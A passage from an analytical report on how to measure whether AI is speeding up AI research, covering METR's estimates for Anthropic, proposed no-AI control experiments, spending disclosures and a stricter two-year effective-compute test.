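| Software progress in the first year, in trend-years | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Pace at the end of the year, relative to trend | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Research effort, relative to no AI | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| Labor acceleration | 6 | 50 |

METR's data for Anthropic cannot clearly distinguish a single jump in progress from a lasting faster pace. At METR's growth rates for compute and software, software accounts for about 63 percent of the growth in effective compute. Overall progress in the first year would then be about 1.5 times its usual amount after a single jump and 1.9 times if the faster pace lasted, and both figures are within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A second year of scores would help much more, because the difference in pace would have grown.

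Labor acceleration, if measured the same way each time, should show sooner whether AI is offsetting the rising difficulty of research. A lab could regularly choose projects at random to go without AI for a few weeks and compare how much useful research each group completes. If losing AI slows projects by the same amount every six months, a fading speed-up is likely, but if the slowdown keeps growing, AI may be offsetting the rising difficulty. Surveys cannot easily replace this experiment because employees' expectations may change along with the technology.

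Experiments like those Ho and Whitfill propose, which test old and new methods at several sizes, could also separate the effects of software from those of compute. OpenAI's loss record would be far more informative if it included such a comparison for the models before and after February 2026. Dating each discovery as well as each model would show whether faster progress came from recent research or from a backlog of earlier discoveries.

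Chan and colleagues recommend that companies report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Combined with records of AI's share of the research, these figures would help show whether faster progress came from AI or from hiring and chips. Outsiders have fewer options, but Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests watching the price of compute. It should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips, though strong customer demand would also raise it.

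METR proposed a stricter test of realised progress in August 2025. The test is met if effective compute grows as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. In a pilot survey, eight experts gave this a median chance of 20 percent and ten highly accurate general forecasters gave it 8 percent. A single jump in research effort would almost never be enough to meet the test. If compute grows at its old pace and normally supplies half of progress, software has to make ten years of progress at its old rate in only two years. That takes a permanent 341-fold jump in effort if effort otherwise doubles annually. Because the test needs two years of data, it would confirm such an acceleration only after most of it had happened.
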